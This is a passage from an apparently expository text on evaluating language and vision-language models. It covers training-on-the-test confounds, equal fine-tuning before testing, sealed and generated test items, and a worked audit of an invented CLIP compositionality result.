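With 1,000 items from 10 templates and a correlation of only 0.1 between items from the same template, the effective sample size is about 92. Writing more templates helps much more than generating more items from each.

*Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (2026), a study of reward training for language models, gives an unusually open account of this problem in its own evaluation. The study generated outputs from eight task templates with 20 repeats each, and the paper states that the 40 rated outputs per condition are not 40 independent tasks. The training and test prompts came from the same task families, and the paper claims no separation between them beyond five held-out items.

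### Giving every model the same preparation

The designs so far test one training method. Comparing finished models from different developers is harder, because they may have had different amounts of training relevant to the test, and the training data is often secret. One solution is to give all the models the same relevant training before testing them.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, did this with 56 language models on two benchmarks, MMLU for general knowledge and GSM8K for school mathematics. They wanted to know why models from after November 2023 did so much better than older ones that had used as much computing power in training. They fitted the formula

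accuracy = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

where C is the computing power, r is the accuracy expected from guessing, and N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. The numbers α and c describe how accuracy rises with computing power. The newer models' average lead at equal computing power is θ, which was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

They then fine-tuned every model on the same data for each benchmark, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. After that, θ was small and no longer statistically significant on either benchmark. Individual models moved by an average of 4.8 places in the MMLU ranking and 7.7 places in the GSM8K ranking, and one moved by 21.

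To check this interpretation, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues created a similar lead by fine-tuning copies of the older models on the task data. The copies outperformed the originals by about as much as the newer models had, and this lead disappeared when both groups received further training.

Researchers found more evidence by changing the format of two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag. Newer models had no clear lead when the test compared the probabilities the model assigned to each possible answer, but they had a large lead when the same questions were presented as lettered multiple choice. The newer models were apparently better at the multiple-choice format. Leaked test items can't easily explain the difference, since the questions were the same both times.

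Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended the design to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned each model separately for each benchmark, on at most 50,000 examples, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models. After fine-tuning, the average agreement between benchmarks' model rankings, measured with Kendall's τ, rose from 0.52 to 0.76, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. For the two mathematics benchmarks, τ rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

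Fine-tuning could create this agreement artificially, for example if some models respond better to that procedure. Zhang and colleagues have some evidence against this. They ranked models by how well they predicted ordinary text before any fine-tuning. For models without instruction training, this ranking agreed well with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, with an average τ of 0.78.

The main objection to this design is that it measures what a model could do after training, not what it does now. Someone who uses a model as released needs to know how it currently performs, and its potential to improve does not help them. Zhang and colleagues accept this objection and recommend using their method alongside direct testing, mainly for choosing a model to adapt.

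Equal preparation also causes a problem when the test evaluates a training method. If NegCLIP and its control both trained on captions made by ARO's rules, the control would probably catch up whether NegCLIP had learned composition or only a shortcut, because the added training is too similar to the method being tested. Equal preparation suits comparisons like that of Janus-Pro and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval, where nobody knows how much of the 17-point lead came from training on similar prompts.

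The choice of practice data can also change the result. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one model on 1,000 examples from different sources, and its accuracy on a mathematics test varied by more than 16 points depending on the source. Their alternative needs only one example with an answer. After practising on it, the model trains on the test questions without their answers and is rewarded for answers that match the majority of its own attempts.

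In published results, several versions of a mathematics model with extra training for reasoning led their base model by 27 points on average. Most of that lead disappeared after training that rewarded the majority answer. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which learned from the outputs of a stronger model, stayed ahead, so the procedure doesn't erase every difference. On a compositionality test, however, it could make things worse, because a model that nearly always prefers "on" to "under" would be rewarded for that preference.

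Preparing every model equally may also improve developers' incentives. *Leaderboard Incentives* models a benchmark as a game in which developers can spend effort on raising their scores. In this model, ordinary testing has no stable outcome, because some developer can always gain by changing strategy. If the organiser fine-tunes every model before testing, then under mild conditions the game has one stable outcome, which ranks the models by their underlying quality. But this only works for models whose developers allow fine-tuning, and some commercial developers don't.

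### Hidden and newly generated items

Hiding the test items prevents developers from training on them, whether on purpose or by accident. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) proposes an exam in which outside authors contribute problems and the organisers seal them. Each developer must submit one finished model before seeing any problems. The organisers run all the models in the same way, then publish the problems and the scoring code.

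Requiring a single submission also limits the selection of favourable results. *LLM Olympiad* cites a report that companies tested up to 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and disclosed only the best. However, the organisers of a sealed exam need new problems every time, and they can compare scores from different years only if they retest some of the same models.

When a test is already public, developers can search their training data for copies of its items. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, checking for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning. This is more thorough than matching strings, but it still checks only for overlap between individual tasks.

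Keeping test items secret or searching the training data for copies of them does not help if the developer knows the template that generated them, because a shortcut learned from the template works equally well on new items. Hidden items are much more useful when the template is also hidden, or when people write the items without one.

Newly generated items are also useful if the designer first removes shortcuts from the template. *TopoPerception* (Zhou, Zheng and Zhao, 2025) tests whether models perceive the overall structure of a pattern, such as how its parts connect. Every item has the same question and answer options, so the text contains no clues to the answer. A program generates each pattern at random, and there are far too many possible patterns to memorise.

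A compositionality test could use the same two captions for thousands of pictures, half showing a red cup left of a blue ball and half the reverse. A model that saw only the captions would score exactly 50%, even after training on the answers. The designer would still have to vary the captions between test sets, because otherwise a developer could train a model to recognise just those two scenes.

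### A worked audit

Suppose a paper reports that a new method, which fine-tunes CLIP with swapped colours, raises its score from 60% to 80% on a test of 2,000 templated items, each with one picture and two captions. All figures in this example are invented. The checks that take the least work come first, because a bad result there can make the more laborious ones unnecessary.

1. **Matched control.** The authors train CLIP on the same pictures and original captions for the same number of steps, without the swapped captions. It scores 65%, so the method itself added 15 points, not 20. If the control had reached 79%, there would be almost nothing left to explain. They repeat both kinds of training three times to make sure the gap is larger than the variation between runs.

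2. **Search for copies.** They find 60 test items in the training data. Even if the new model got all 60 right and the control only 65% of them, that would account for 1 point. A gain that disappeared when they deleted the copies would have pointed to leakage.

3. **Trained blind baseline.** A language model picks the right caption 52% of the time before training on the test's text and 74% afterwards. The authors sort the items by bias score. On the more biased half, the method gains 24 points over the control, and on the other half it gains 6. No gain on the less biased half would have suggested that the method had learned only from the text.

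4. **New templates.** They write 20 templates with different word orders and sentence structures, and use none of them to choose the model. The control scores 62% and the method 67%. The gain of 5 points has a 95% interval from 1 to 9, calculated across templates instead of items. The method removes 43% of the control's errors on the original test but only 13% here, so the ceiling doesn't explain the smaller gain. An interval centred on zero would have counted as a failure.

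5. **True edits and second pictures.** When one edited caption is true and the other false, accuracy rises from 60% to 64%, so the method has not merely learned to reject edited captions. No improvement here would have suggested that it had. The authors then add a picture for each wrong caption, and the group score goes from 17% to 18%, a difference well within the margin of error. They can't claim that the model got better at telling the two scenes apart.

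6. **Train-by-test grid.** They train another model on replaced words and test both models on new templates of both kinds. Each gains 5 points on its own kind of edit and 1 point on the other. This doesn't show that the gain on swaps is false, but it rules out a claim about compositionality in general.

7. **Sealed test.** The authors freeze the model and send it to another group, which has written 1,500 items without templates. The method beats the control by 4 points, with a margin of error of 3. A result near zero would have cast doubt on the 5 points from the new templates, because the authors wrote those templates themselves.

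Equal preparation is missing from the list because the control would then practise on the same kind of caption that the method adds.

The paper's abstract should give the gain of about 5 points on new templates alongside the 15-point gain on the original test, and say that the group score did not clearly improve. The paper should include the scores of the original CLIP, the control and the new model on every test, and the blind scores before and after training. It should also state which templates the training and test data share, how many versions of the method the authors tried, and which test they used to choose among them.
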